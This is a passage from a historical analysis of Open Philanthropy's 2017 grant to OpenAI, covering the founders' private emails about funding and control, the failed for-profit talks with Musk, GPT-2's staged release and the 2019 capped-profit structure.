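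He knew of no convincing argument that it was impossible. He also thought the previous 30 years had shown that learning algorithms with a lot of data and computation did surprisingly well compared with methods that depended on understanding how people think. He argued that someone in 1990, if forced to write down a concrete way that AGI might work, could easily have given the same kind of system a probability of 10% to 20%, and that nothing since then had made it look less likely.

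Christiano thought that if prosaic AGI was possible at all, there was a significant chance of roughly human-level AI within 10 to 20 years. He guessed that an hour of safety research was worth about ten times as much if AI came within 15 years as if it came later. So even a fairly unlikely scenario could deserve most of the attention. For example, if AI had a 20% chance of coming within 15 years, that scenario would account for 71% of the value of the research (0.2 × 10 = 2.0, out of 2.0 + 0.8 = 2.8). Open Philanthropy reasoned about OpenAI in much the same way.

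This was the clearest public statement from within the funder's circle that existing methods might be enough. It was far from a scaling law, because Christiano did not estimate how much computation would be needed or what it would cost. He also expected superhuman systems to come from reinforcement learning, in which a program learns by trial and reward, and thought other approaches would need new ideas. A reader who accepted all of it would not have concluded that the next large advance would come from predicting the next word of a text.

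He did write about competition, arguing that if everyone agreed to use only AI systems that people could control, anyone could gain an economic advantage by cheating, and even a few cheats might quickly overtake the honest majority. He was describing a future in which many organisations use powerful AI, not making a forecast about OpenAI and Google. But the worry that the pursuit of commercial advantage would make people less cautious was public four months before the grant.

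### Advisers in the same house

At the end of the page, Open Philanthropy disclosed that its advisers Amodei and Christiano lived in the same house as Karnofsky. Karnofsky was also engaged to Amodei's sister, Daniela.

These ties gave Open Philanthropy much better information than most donors had. Karnofsky could ask two people at the laboratory what they were working on and how much computing they needed, without waiting for a quarterly report. Researchers are also likely to be franker with a friend at home than with a funder in a meeting. This is a reasonable argument that Open Philanthropy should have foreseen OpenAI's money problems, especially since the founders were discussing them privately during 2017. However, there is no public evidence that the subject came up at home, and a duty of confidentiality to OpenAI might have prevented them from discussing it.

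The same people were also a source of bias. Open Philanthropy chose OpenAI and DeepMind as the leading laboratories largely on the judgement of its technical advisers, two of whom worked at OpenAI. One of them, Amodei, had also helped to produce the 10% forecast, which made a large bet on a leading laboratory look sensible, so any optimism on his part could have influenced both the forecast and the choice of laboratory. This bias could arise without bad faith, because people tend to think well of the place where they have chosen to work. Karnofsky would also have found it hard to treat his future brother-in-law's employer as he would treat a stranger's.

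In *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, his companion post from 2016, Karnofsky listed the risk of an "echo chamber" in which close advisers and the effective altruism community (people who try to use evidence to do the most good) reinforced his views. To guard against it, he and his colleagues had asked 35 AI researchers they didn't know well for a conversation and had spoken to 25 of them. They met fewer strong sceptics than they expected, but several prominent researchers they thought might be very sceptical declined to talk. Because the conversations were about the risks of AI in general, they were a reasonable check on the forecast but a weak one on the choice of OpenAI.

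Open Philanthropy deliberately gave major weight to the judgement of individual leaders and programme officers, as Karnofsky (2016) explained in *Evolution of my views on potential risks of advanced artificial intelligence*. This probably made the problem worse. The approach helps a funder make unusual bets, which committees tend to reject, but it also meant that fewer people could catch one leader's blind spot before the organisation made a $30 million grant. Open Philanthropy did talk to other laboratories and safety groups before deciding on OpenAI, and it disclosed the ties, so readers could discount its judgement.

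### Hoffman's criticism and the later defences

In *An OpenAI board seat is surprisingly expensive*, Hoffman (2017) argued in April that $30 million was small beside OpenAI's billion-dollar pledges. He concluded that OpenAI was really getting a public endorsement from a funder whose other AI safety grants added up to less than this one. He added in the comments that if the money was large for OpenAI, Open Philanthropy was enlarging an organisation whose mission he thought made AI more dangerous.

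Karnofsky defended the grant in a 2023 Dwarkesh Podcast interview, *Holden Karnofsky — History's most important century*. He accepted that faster AI progress is bad in that it leaves less time to prepare. But he thought OpenAI had set some important precedents and cared more about the risks of advanced AI than whatever company would have existed in its place. Open Philanthropy had also gained a board seat for a few years at a crucial early stage. He ranked the grant as "not one of the worse ones". By then his wife, Daniela Amodei, had co-founded Anthropic, a rival of OpenAI, so he had no obvious financial reason to flatter OpenAI, though he did have a reason to defend his own decision.

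Moskovitz, Open Philanthropy's main donor, discussed the grant's effect in comments on the Effective Altruism Forum. The comments appear on his user page, so they are almost certainly his. After looking back at messages from 2016 and talking to Karnofsky, he concluded that OpenAI would certainly have started without the grant. He thought it would most likely have raised its next money sooner and set up its for-profit company earlier, or that the other early donors might have promised more. He hoped that Open Philanthropy had slowed the race by taking part, and he very much doubted that it had sped it up.

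His first scenario is plausible, within limits. If Open Philanthropy paid in equal yearly amounts, it had paid about $20 million by March 2019, when OpenAI announced its capped-profit company. That would cover about eight months of costs at the 2017 rate of spending, and less if spending had grown. The grant may therefore have delayed the arrival of investors by some months, but a delay of several years is harder to believe.

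His alternative scenario looks weaker now. In April 2026 OpenAI's lawyer told the jury in Musk's lawsuit that Musk had stopped his quarterly donations during talks about OpenAI's future (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2026). The lawyer was trying to make Musk look bad, but Musk himself testified that he had given only $38 million, according to Bloomberg Government's *Musk Put on Defensive Over His Financial Commitment to OpenAI*. If the most prominent donor was withdrawing in 2017, other donors might not have replaced Open Philanthropy.

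A critic in the same exchange compared AI research to drawing balls from an urn at $1 million a draw, with a 1% chance each time of an impressive model. On those invented numbers, the $105 million from other donors gives a 65% chance of at least one success, and Open Philanthropy's $30 million raises it to 74%, which would be a real acceleration. Moskovitz thought the analogy was bad. He had sat on the board of Vicarious through many rounds of fundraising, and investors there had responded to a good story and to smaller milestones. If he was right, OpenAI could have replaced the $30 million without a spectacular result, and the grant made little difference to how fast it progressed.

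The board seat is much harder to assess. Moskovitz wrote that Karnofsky had kept safety and governance in front of OpenAI's leaders, and that legal reasons limited what anyone could share. His account is credible but thin evidence for a grant whose whole case rested on influence. Karnofsky left the board in 2021 because of his wife's role at Anthropic. Helen Toner, a former Open Philanthropy analyst, later served on the board and was one of the directors who dismissed Altman in November 2023. He returned within days, and most of those directors lost their seats. People with a strong interest in safety therefore held some formal power at OpenAI for several years after the grant, but their attempt to use it against the chief executive failed.

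### What a careful reader could have added in March 2017

The omission of outside investors was the easiest to spot. Open Philanthropy had named three laboratories that might fit its description, OpenAI, DeepMind and Vicarious, and only OpenAI relied on donations. Karnofsky's own 2016 post mentioned that Google had bought DeepMind for $500 million and that Vicarious had reportedly raised $72 million. Two cases are far too few for a proper estimate, but they are enough to raise the question of why OpenAI would be different. Moskovitz was in an especially good position to ask, because he had watched Vicarious raise its money.

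In April 2017, a commenter on Hoffman's post pointed out that a billion dollars in pledges was far from a billion dollars in the bank, so $30 million might be a much larger share of what OpenAI could spend than the pledges suggested. The comment came a few weeks after the grant but relied only on information available before it.

The cost of training was less obvious. OpenAI had not yet published its figures on the growth of training compute, and Baidu would not publish its measurements for another nine months. Karnofsky's remarks about hardware were available, and a careful reader could have learned from the January 2017 paper by Noam Shazeer and colleagues that Google wanted far larger models. This was enough to justify asking how OpenAI would pay for its computers in 2020, but not enough to predict a bill of hundreds of millions of dollars.

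Open Philanthropy had already considered the risk of a commercial race in 2016, when Karnofsky warned in his companion post that institutions "racing" to deploy powerful AI might not take enough precautions. It could have repeated this warning on the grant page and asked whether a third well-funded laboratory would make a race more likely. The post's examples of how a funder might do harm while trying to do good include provoking exaggerated press coverage and premature regulation. They don't include speeding up AI by funding it, probably because Karnofsky expected AI progress to be good on the whole and thought that existing systems posed few risks.

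Hardly anyone could have predicted the exact form of the capped-profit company. A reader could only have predicted the pressure that led to it.

Open Philanthropy had more reason to plan for that pressure than the overall probability suggested, because it valued OpenAI mainly for the scenario in which transformative AI comes early. In that scenario the leading laboratories would be making rapid progress, and wealthy companies would want a part of it. Suppose, for illustration, that OpenAI had a 60% chance of soon needing far more money than donors could give if AI was coming early, and a 15% chance otherwise. With a 10% chance of early AI, the overall probability is 0.1 × 0.6 + 0.9 × 0.15, or about 20%. But most of the grant's expected value lay in the early scenario, so the 60% mattered more for planning.

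On the public evidence alone, a fair estimate in March 2017 might have been a 20% to 35% chance that OpenAI would take outside investors by the end of the grant. That was high enough to justify adding a question about funding and legal structure to the yearly reviews. It might also have justified a grant condition, such as requiring OpenAI to give notice before changing its structure, or letting Open Philanthropy keep a board seat while the non-profit was in control. Karnofsky was planning for a risk 20 years away, but he later described his board seat as lasting a few years.

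OpenAI might have refused such terms. Moskovitz recalled Altman's attitude as roughly that he would love to have Open Philanthropy on board but wouldn't mind if it said no. A funder has little bargaining power with a recipient who feels that way. The board seat already provided part of what a condition would have, though, because a board member normally learns of a change in legal structure before the public does and gets a vote on it.

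## What OpenAI's founders said in private about money, control and openness, 2015 to 2018

Less than four months after Open Philanthropy announced its grant, OpenAI's founders were privately discussing whether OpenAI should remain a non-profit. Outsiders could read about this from 2024, when Musk sued and both sides began publishing old emails. The fullest collection, *OpenAI Email Archives*, combines court exhibits with messages that OpenAI posted in its own defence. The two sides chose most of these documents to help their case. Nearly all of the messages went to or from Musk and the people working for him, so they show his dealings with the founders in detail but only partly show what other donors and directors heard.

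### The public version, December 2015

OpenAI (2015) introduced itself on 11 December as a non-profit research company, "unconstrained by a need to generate financial return". It said it would strongly encourage its researchers to publish and would share any patents with the world. Its backers had committed $1 billion, of which it expected to spend only "a tiny fraction" in the next few years. They included Musk, Altman, the investors Reid Hoffman and Peter Thiel, and Amazon's cloud-computing business.

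The press made this sound firmer than it was. Higginbotham (2015), in *Elon Musk, Amazon Create Artificial Intelligence Research Center*, reported that technology giants were investing $1 billion and that any advances would be public. But OpenAI had only said it would encourage publication, and it also expected to work with companies to deploy new technologies. Its announcement originally included a safety limit as well. The copy in Conn (2015), *OpenAI Announced*, made on the day, says that AI should be as widely distributed "as is possible safely", while OpenAI's website now has only "as possible".

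### Where the billion dollars came from

Altman had proposed the project to Musk on 25 May 2015 as a "Manhattan Project for AI" at Y Combinator, the start-up investor Altman ran. A non-profit would hold the technology for the world, and the staff would get "startup-like compensation if it works". In a June email he explained that the researchers would receive shares in Y Combinator, so their reward would not depend on what they built. He suggested five people to govern the project: Musk, Bill Gates, the eBay founder Pierre Omidyar, Moskovitz and himself. There is no sign that Moskovitz saw this email.

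On 20 November, three weeks before the launch, Musk wrote that an ordinary company with a parallel non-profit would probably be better than the planned structure. OpenAI announced its capped-profit company more than three years later.

Two days later Musk also told Altman and Greg Brockman, who became OpenAI's chief technology officer, to announce a $1 billion pledge. They had planned to raise $100 million, but Musk wanted a larger figure "to avoid sounding hopeless" next to Google and Facebook, and he promised to cover whatever the other donors didn't provide. The $1 billion that reassured outsiders therefore depended largely on his informal promise. A funder who asked OpenAI in early 2017 how much each donor had legally promised might well have found this out.

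Salaries pushed up OpenAI's costs almost immediately. The day after the launch, OpenAI raised the founding team's pay by $100,000 each, to $275,000 plus shares. In February 2016 Brockman told Musk that one founding member had turned down a verbal offer of about $1.25 million a year from Facebook, and that a candidate was earning $800,000 there. Musk replied that OpenAI should do whatever it took to hire the best people.

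### Openness as a temporary policy

On 2 January 2016 Musk forwarded his co-founders an email from an unnamed critic, who argued that open-sourcing AI could make it more dangerous and cited a post making the same case on the blog Slate Star Codex, published six days after OpenAI's launch. Sutskever answered within the hour. He wrote that if AI could improve itself very suddenly, and safe AI was harder to build than unsafe AI, publishing everything would help an unscrupulous person with a lot of hardware to build the unsafe kind. He concluded that OpenAI should become less open as it got closer to building AI. He added that the "Open" in its name meant that everyone should benefit from AI once it existed, and that it was "totally OK to not share the science", to which Musk replied "Yup".

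OpenAI quoted this email in March 2024 to show that Musk had accepted less openness, which it does. But the quotation stops just before Sutskever's remark that sharing everything was the right strategy in the short and possibly medium term "for recruitment purposes". Readers of OpenAI's post would not have learned that openness was partly a way to hire people.

Apart from the remark about recruitment, the founders' views on openness were partly public. In March 2016 Brockman drafted an answer for a fact-checker at *Wired*, saying that giving away research was best in the short term but might not be later, for example if a technology was dangerous. He clearly didn't mind the public knowing this. Open Philanthropy had noticed the change by the time of its grant. So a donor who felt betrayed only because OpenAI later published less would have a weak complaint.

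However, the founders had discussed secrecy only for safety reasons. A commercial argument for secrecy appears in the emails two years later, on 31 January 2018, when Andrej Karpathy, a founding member who had moved to Tesla, told Musk that if OpenAI could not seriously compete with Google, its open research might be helping Google "for free".

### From clever ideas to large computers

In September 2016, long before its 2019 investment, Microsoft offered OpenAI $60 million worth of computing over three years for $10 million. In return OpenAI would evaluate some of Microsoft's software and promote it to other developers. Musk wrote that the terms made him feel nauseous, and Microsoft dropped the promotion and agreed that either side could leave at any time. At list prices the discount was $50 million, more than Musk gave OpenAI in total, although list prices overstate what large customers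 pay. The deal doesn't seem to have tied OpenAI to Microsoft, since in December 2018 Altman told Musk he was working on moving OpenAI's computing from Google to Microsoft.

In February 2016 Sutskever still ranked computer clusters below ideas. On 12 June 2017 he wrote to Musk that 95% of progress came from being able to run big experiments quickly. Clusters had once been useful only for running many small experiments at the same time, he said, so a university could keep up with Google. But researchers had recently learned to combine hundreds of chips on one experiment, making it a hundred times larger without taking much longer. The smallest competitive cluster was therefore 10 to 100 times bigger than before. He wanted ten times as many graphics chips within two months.

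A month later he estimated the cost. He wanted to go from 600 chips to 5,000 as soon as possible. Buying the chips would cost up to $12 million, and running them for the next year another $5–6 million. Together, those costs were more than one and a half times Open Philanthropy's yearly payment. After that first year, spending on hardware would have to grow exponentially every year, although he thought OpenAI could build AGI "with less than $10B in hardware". Ten billion dollars is about 74 times what donors gave the non-profit in its whole history. He told Musk that funding was the biggest thing outside OpenAI's direct control.

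OpenAI has said it realised in "early 2017" that it needed billions of dollars, but the emails it published to support this are from June and July. The timing matters for judging the March 2017 grant. If nobody at OpenAI had worked out the cost by March, Karnofsky could have asked the right question and received a reassuring answer. No dated document shows whether anyone had.

Sutskever was also very confident about research results. He predicted that within three years researchers would completely solve robotics, and that AI would prove a long-standing unproven theorem and consistently win programming competitions. None of that had happened by July 2020. He also promised that OpenAI would completely solve adversarial examples, which are inputs altered slightly to fool a model, by the end of August 2017, and it did not. His prediction of convincing chatbots came closer to being right. An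 insider who heard all of these claims in 2017 would have had some reason to doubt the $10 billion too.

### Amodei's memo on scaling

Dario Amodei says he made a more general case for scaling that year. In Patel's interview *Dario Amodei — "We are near the end of the exponential"* (2026), he described a document from 2017 called "The Big Blob of Compute Hypothesis". It argued that clever new methods matter very little, and he recalled listing seven things that do:

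- the amount of compute
- the quantity of data
- the quality and breadth of the data
- how long training lasts
- a training goal that keeps working at any scale, such as predicting the next word or winning a game
- two technical points about keeping the calculations numerically stable.

The date of Amodei's document is uncertain. He said that GPT-1, OpenAI's first large language model, had just come out when he wrote it, but OpenAI published GPT-1 in June 2018. He also said that Rich Sutton's essay "The Bitter Lesson", which makes a similar argument, came a couple of years later. Sutton published it in March 2019, which fits 2017 better. *On Dwarkesh Patel's 2026 Podcast With Dario Amodei*, a commentary on the interview, takes the view that he did not revise his views after the fact. Sutskever's emails are better support because they have firm dates and make part of the same argument.

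The memo wasn't mainly about language models. Amodei said that people were also scaling up programs for robotics and games, and in 2017 OpenAI's leaders were betting on games. Sutskever called self-play, in which programs improve by competing against each other, a key path to AGI, and Brockman still described it as OpenAI's credible path in January 2018. Amodei recalled that when he first saw the scaling results in 2019, he gave the idea only about a 50% chance. So insiders in 2017 had better reason than outsiders to expect compute to matter and cost a lot, but little reason to expect the product to be a chatbot.

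It is not clear who read the memo. Karnofsky may have heard the argument from his housemate, but that is a guess.

### The fight over a for-profit company

On 13 July 2017 Brockman wrote to Shivon Zilis, a go-between for Musk and OpenAI, that Musk thought a non-profit had been right early on but might not be now. Brockman said he and Sutskever agreed. They had been talking about merging with Cerebras, a start-up designing AI chips. On 21 July Brockman proposed that OpenAI stay a non-profit until the end of the year, become a for-profit company doing research and hardware in 2018, and eventually become a government project.

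At the 2026 trial, according to WTOP, Altman and Sutskever traced the search for capital to 11 August 2017, when OpenAI's program beat a leading professional in a one-on-one game of Dota 2. The July messages show that the talks were already under way, so even sworn recollections from the main participants can be off by a month. The win probably did speed up the talks. Musk wrote that evening that it was time for OpenAI's next step and called the win "the triggering event".

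The negotiations lasted about six weeks. Brockman and Sutskever wanted to raise $200 million to $1 billion initially, because they expected the data centre alone to cost $100 million. Musk wanted 50–60% of the shares, the post of chief executive and the right to name four directors, while Altman, Brockman and Sutskever would hold three seats between them. He expected the board to grow to twelve or sixteen people, and with sixteen his four directors would have a quarter of the votes. PBS's *Elon Musk tells his side of OpenAI's beginnings* reports his testimony that his majority would have shrunk as new investors joined, as it did at Tesla. Musk's wealth manager had already registered a public benefit corporation for the venture on 15 September. This type of company can make a profit but also has a stated public purpose.

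On 20 September Sutskever and Brockman backed out, writing to Musk and Altman that the terms could leave Musk with "unilateral absolute control over the AGI". They also told Altman that they didn't understand why he cared so much about being chief executive. Musk replied nine minutes later that he would stop funding OpenAI until they firmly committed to stay. Altman wrote the next morning that he was still enthusiastic about the non-profit.

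Sutskever and Brockman also admitted in the email that they had let the prospect of a financial return in two or three years drive their decisions, and that this was why they had not objected to Musk's control earlier. OpenAI has since attributed the change of structure to the cost of computing. That was clearly a large part of the reason, but by the two founders' own account, the prospect of personal gain also influenced the 2017 talks.

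Musk's side has also quoted selectively. One of his court filings said he had wanted OpenAI to remain "essentially" philanthropic. OpenAI's *The truth Elon left out* (2026) printed more of the notes from that September 2017 call, in which Musk asked how to move from a non-profit to a company that was essentially philanthropic. In the same call he said the non-profit should continue in some form. He therefore supported roughly the kind of structure he later sued over, although he expected to control it. The published texts also differ in small ways. In the court's copy of the 20 September email, the founders were considering a final commitment "given the non-solicit agreement", while OpenAI's copy has "(even the non-solicit agreement)".

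### Brockman's journal

The for-profit plan had now been officially dropped. On 22 September Zilis told Musk that Brockman and Sutskever wanted to continue with the non-profit, and that almost everyone at OpenAI had heard that the plan was off.

Brockman's journal entry of 6 November shows that he and Sutskever had not really given up the idea. After a breakfast with Sutskever, he wrote that they "truly want the b-corp", meaning a public benefit corporation. He ranked this first on a list of options, provided it had a suitable control structure, followed by a well-funded non-profit and then leaving to do their own thing. They were not willing to tell Musk they were committed to the non-profit, because "if three months later we're doing b-corp then it was a lie".

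Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Microsoft Lose Last Chance to Avoid Trial With Musk* reports that the judge quoted both Zilis's email and the journal when she let the case proceed in January 2026. Musk's lawyers argue that the two together prove he was given false assurances. OpenAI answers that Brockman and Sutskever refused Musk's terms because they didn't want to mislead him. The jury never decided which reading was right.

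Brockman was writing for himself, so the entry is better evidence of his thinking than any email to Musk. But he was changing his mind as he wrote. In one line he wants Musk out, and in another he says converting the non-profit without Musk would be "morally bankrupt", so a single line quoted alone can support very different theories of his intentions.

According to the same entry, Musk said he had given about 70% of the cash and that people named on OpenAI's website had contributed nothing. He complained that Moskovitz had donated but never showed up in person, and he predicted that donors would "run to the hills" when they saw the $10 billion figure. Brockman thought OpenAI needed at most $150 million for 2018, five times its 2017 spending.

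### Routes that OpenAI did not take

After giving up on a new company, Musk proposed that OpenAI join Tesla. OpenAI says this would have given it a $1 billion budget immediately, but the founders didn't want to work there. In January 2018 they considered an initial coin offering, a sale of digital tokens to the public, which might have raised $10 billion and involved a for-profit subsidiary. On 21 January Altman warned Musk that some of the safety team had many concerns about the offering. OpenAI says that Musk backed the idea at first, but on 31 January he wrote that it would make OpenAI lose its credibility.

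The same day, Musk told the founders that OpenAI was "on a path of certain failure relative to Google". Karpathy had just sent him a chart of papers submitted to a leading machine-learning conference that showed Google far ahead. In a longer email that night, Karpathy argued that large amounts of compute would be necessary for AGI and possibly sufficient. He estimated DeepMind's 2016 operating expenses at $250 million, before computing costs, and concluded that only Tesla could earn enough to pay for something on Google's scale. Much of this argument relied on public information. Alphabet published its profits and the conference published its decisions, so an attentive outsider could have seen that OpenAI was badly outspent.

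Brockman replied the same evening that he wanted OpenAI to try its best to remain a non-profit. But he also reported that the people he and Sutskever had approached had some appetite for donating and a "very large appetite" for investing. He hoped OpenAI would grow from 100 staff at the end of 2018 to 900 two years later.

Musk left the board in February 2018. At a farewell meeting he told the staff to pursue the path they saw to raising billions of dollars a year. A month later Zilis reported that Altman was considering letting four or five large companies invest, with returns capped at 50 times their money. In April, the month OpenAI published its Charter of principles, Altman was planning a subsidiary that would raise its first round within six weeks, with most of the money probably coming from Reid Hoffman.

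The plan took almost a year to become public. Meanwhile, in December 2018, Altman told Musk that OpenAI had enough money for about two years even with aggressive growth. Musk replied on 26 December that even several hundred million dollars wouldn't be enough: "This needs billions per year immediately or forget it." He also put OpenAI's chance of mattering next to Google at 0%, which proved much less accurate than his estimate of the cost.

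In 2017, predicting that OpenAI would become a capped-profit company would have taken luck, but it was easier to predict that it would stop being a non-profit funded only by donations. The founders had considered merging with a chip company, forming a company under Musk, joining Tesla, selling tokens and taking capped investments, and any of these would have ended that arrangement. Only a very large increase in donations would have preserved it, and Altman saw a definite path only to tens of millions of dollars.

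### What Karnofsky and the other donors could have known

| Date | Information | Who had it at the time | Published |
|---|---|---|---|
| November 2015 | Musk's promise to cover the rest of the $1 billion | Musk, Altman, Brockman | 2024 |
| January 2016 | Openness to lessen over time | Musk, Altman, Brockman, Sutskever | 2024 |
| June–July 2017 | Sutskever's cost estimates | Musk, Brockman, Sutskever, perhaps a few others | 2024 |
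| July–September 2017 | For-profit talks | The negotiators, much of the staff, Karnofsky by 22 September | 2024 |
| November 2017 | Brockman's journal | Brockman | 2026 |
| January 2018 | Coin offering | The founders, Musk, some safety staff, then probably all staff | 2024 |
| February 2018 | Musk's farewell advice to raise billions | Staff at the meeting | 2024 |
| March–April 2018 | Capped returns | Altman, Musk, Zilis, possible investors | 2024 |

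The evidence about Karnofsky is one sentence in Zilis's email of 22 September 2017. She wrote that, according to Altman, "Holden was irked by the move to for-profit" and had possibly offered substantially more money if OpenAI stayed a non-profit, but had not firmly committed to it. By her account, Altman mentioned $100 million.

This account is third-hand, because Altman told Zilis about Karnofsky's reaction and Zilis passed it on to Musk. Altman also had a reason to exaggerate the size of the offer, since he was trying to show that donations could work. But it would be an odd thing to invent, and it fits Karnofsky's position as a director and the representative of a major donor. Karnofsky very probably knew about the for-profit plan within six months of the grant, and he probably opposed it.

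The email doesn't show when he first heard, whether he had seen the $10 billion estimate, or whether he knew how much control Musk was demanding. The published emails from 2018 don't mention him, though the court or OpenAI may have blacked out his name. As a director he should have heard about the coin offering, but there is no document to confirm it.

If Karnofsky heard only that the for-profit plan had been dropped, he had some reason to relax. He also had more bargaining power, because Musk, who had been giving twice as much as Open Philanthropy, had just stopped, and Open Philanthropy probably still had about two yearly payments to make. Its first annual review was due the next spring. This was probably the best time to ask for written conditions about OpenAI's structure.

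An extra $100 million would not have solved the problem, because it would have lasted only eight months at Brockman's upper estimate of $150 million in spending for 2018. A director who knew that estimate, and that the founders had just spent the summer negotiating a for-profit company, might reasonably have put the chance that OpenAI would have outside investors by March 2020 at about 60%. That is about twice what the public evidence supported in March 2017. If he had also read Brockman's journal, he could have put the chance at 75% or higher.

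Other donors had much less information. Tallinn's gift became public in February 2018, the same month that Musk told OpenAI's staff to raise billions. The published emails don't show whether anyone told Tallinn, or any other new donor, that OpenAI's leaders were already looking for investors.

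## GPT-2, the capped-profit company and the Microsoft investment in 2019

Two months after announcing Tallinn's gift, OpenAI gave outsiders a clearer hint that it would need far more money than donors were providing. Over the next fifteen months it announced a statement of principles, two language models, a new legal structure and a billion-dollar deal with Microsoft. These announcements were public, so their dates show fairly exactly when outsiders could know of each development rather than having to predict it.

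### The Charter of April 2018

Timelines Wiki, a website of chronologies, dates the OpenAI Charter to 9 April 2018. In the charter, OpenAI said it expected to need "substantial resources" and would work to minimise conflicts of interest among its employees and stakeholders. It said it had to be at the cutting edge of what AI could do, because policy and safety advocacy alone would not be enough. It also said it would stop competing with another careful project, and start helping it, if that project came close to building AGI first. The typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance of success within two years.

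OpenAI also expected that "safety and security concerns will reduce our traditional publishing in the future". The founders had agreed on this privately in January 2016, but once OpenAI published the Charter in April 2018, donors could know without inside information that openness was temporary. Like Open Philanthropy's grant page, the Charter gave no commercial reason for secrecy.

Nine days later Clark (2018), who worked on policy at OpenAI, attached the Charter to his testimony to Congress. The programmer Simon Willison compared the mission statements in OpenAI's public filings year by year and found that in 2018 OpenAI dropped a sentence about wanting to share its plans and capabilities openly. These filings usually appear many months after the year they cover, so few donors could have seen this one in time.

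The Charter's remark about resources was vague and could have meant $100 million from philanthropists or $10 billion from investors. It became more informative in May, when OpenAI published its estimate that the largest training runs were growing about elevenfold a year. Together, the two documents meant that OpenAI had committed itself to staying at the front of its field while doing so became far more expensive every year. In mid-2018, when Altman was already planning to raise the first round, a careful outsider might have put the chance of outside investors by March 2020 at about 40%, up from the 20% to 35% that seemed fair in March 2017.

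### GPT-1 and GPT-2

OpenAI published GPT-1 in June 2018. The model had 117 million parameters and learned to predict the next word by training on several thousand books. OpenAI then trained it further on labelled examples of each task, such as answering questions. The earlier training on unlabelled text helped the model learn these tasks, whereas Sutskever had said in 2015 that unsupervised learning had no important application yet.

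GPT-2 followed in February 2019 and was mostly a larger version of GPT-1, with more than ten times the parameters and training data. According to OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019), it had 1.5 billion parameters and learned from 40 gigabytes of text on 8 million web pages. To get text of reasonable quality, OpenAI used only pages that Reddit users had linked to in posts with at least three net votes.

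OpenAI tested GPT-2 without any further training on the tasks, a method known as zero-shot testing. On several tests of reading and common sense it beat the best earlier systems:

| Test | Task | GPT-2 | Previous best | People |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Winograd Schema Challenge | work out what a pronoun refers to | 70.7% | 63.7% | over 92% |
| LAMBADA | guess the last word of a passage | 63.2% | 59.2% | over 95% |
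| Children's Book Test | fill in a missing common noun | 93.3% | 85.7% | 96% |

GPT-2 closed about three-quarters of the gap between earlier systems and people on the Children's Book Test, but only about a tenth of it on LAMBADA. It was far behind specialised systems at translating, summarising and answering questions. When the topic was common in its training text, such as Brexit, it wrote a reasonable passage about half the time. It sometimes described impossible events, such as fires burning under water.

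The perplexity scores were more useful to someone interested in scaling. GPT-2 lowered the best perplexity from 39.1 to 18.3 on WikiText-2, a small collection of Wikipedia articles, but only from 18.3 to 17.5 on WikiText-103, which has about fifty times as much training text. Earlier systems had learned from each collection's own text, so GPT-2 improved most on them where they had little training text. This fits the view that much of a model's performance depended on the quantity of text it was trained on.

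A reader could also have checked GPT-2 against Baidu's curve. At six characters a word, GPT-2's 40 gigabytes of training text is nearly 7 billion words, for which Baidu's formula for word models predicts a perplexity of about 18.5, close to GPT-2's two Wikipedia scores. The agreement is partly luck, because GPT-2 used a newer design and the tests were different, and it scored 35.8 on a collection of old newspaper text. But nothing in the results suggested that the curve was about to flatten.

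OpenAI expected the scores to rise further with more compute and data, though it called this a hypothesis and did not publish a fitted curve. By February 2019 it had also publicly listed uses it could foresee, including writing assistants, more capable dialogue agents, translation and speech recognition. It did not suggest that dialogue agents would matter more than the others.

### Withholding the model

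OpenAI at first released only a small version of GPT-2 because it feared that people would use the full model to produce fake news, spam and impersonations. It quoted the Charter's statement that it expected safety and security concerns to reduce its publishing, and called the decision an experiment. It admitted that it wasn't sure the decision was right and that other researchers could reproduce the work.

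In May OpenAI turned this into a plan to release larger versions one at a time. *Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman et al., 2019) explained that the gaps between releases left time to study the risks of each size. MIT Technology Review put the first version at 8% of the full model's size and the second at roughly a quarter. By August, when OpenAI published *GPT-2 6-month follow-up*, it had released a version with 774 million parameters, about half the full size. It released the full model on 5 November, and noted in *GPT-2* (2019) that others had released larger language models since August.

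OpenAI withheld the full GPT-2 model for less than nine months and gave safety as the reason. In 2017, Open Philanthropy had expected this kind of secrecy and roughly approved of it. A donor who worried about openness could reasonably have been reassured by how OpenAI handled GPT-2.

### How the capped-profit company worked

On 11 March 2019, less than a month after announcing GPT-2, OpenAI (2019) announced OpenAI LP. It said it had decided to scale much faster than it had planned at its founding and would need to invest "billions of dollars in upcoming years" in cloud computing, staff and supercomputers. Musk had privately given the founders a similar figure eleven weeks earlier.

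OpenAI LP was a limited partnership, in which a general partner runs the business and limited partners share in the returns without controlling it. The original non-profit controlled the general partner, and investors and employees were limited partners. Most of OpenAI's staff, then about 100 people, moved into the partnership. Every investor and employee had to sign an agreement that the company's duty to the Charter came first, even if that meant losing some or all of their money.

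Two rules limited conflicts of interest on the non-profit's board. Only a minority of directors could hold a financial stake in the partnership at any time. Only directors without a stake could vote on decisions where the investors' interests might conflict with the mission, such as payouts.

The cap limited the total amount each limited partner could ever receive. For first-round investors it was 100 times their investment, twice the figure Altman had been considering a year earlier. OpenAI negotiated caps separately with each investor and expected lower ones in later rounds. Anything above the cap belonged to the non-profit.

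If an investor put $10 million into the first round in return for 1% of all future profits, that investor's return would be capped at $1 billion.

| Total profits paid out | 1% share | Investor keeps | Passes to the non-profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| $5 billion | $50 million | $50 million | nothing |
| $50 billion | $500 million | $500 million | nothing |
| $100 billion | $1 billion | $1 billion | nothing |
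| $300 billion | $3 billion | $1 billion | $2 billion |

Until the company had paid out $100 billion, this investor would want profits as any shareholder does. The cap changed who would get the money if OpenAI became extremely profitable, but it did little to reduce commercial pressure in the years before that, when OpenAI would be choosing its products and partners.

The cap also worked only as long as OpenAI kept it. In the announcement, OpenAI wrote that it might update the structure as the world changed. By 2021 Altman was saying that the caps for new investors had fallen to single-digit multiples, as OpenAI had promised, according to the forum post *Info on OpenAI's "profit cap"*. But Musk's lawyers later argued that Microsoft's 2023 investment had removed the caps, according to Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026).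 At the $852 billion valuation of 2026, an undiluted 1% stake would be worth about $8.5 billion, and a 100-fold cap would have sent most of that to the non-profit.

### How people reacted in 2019

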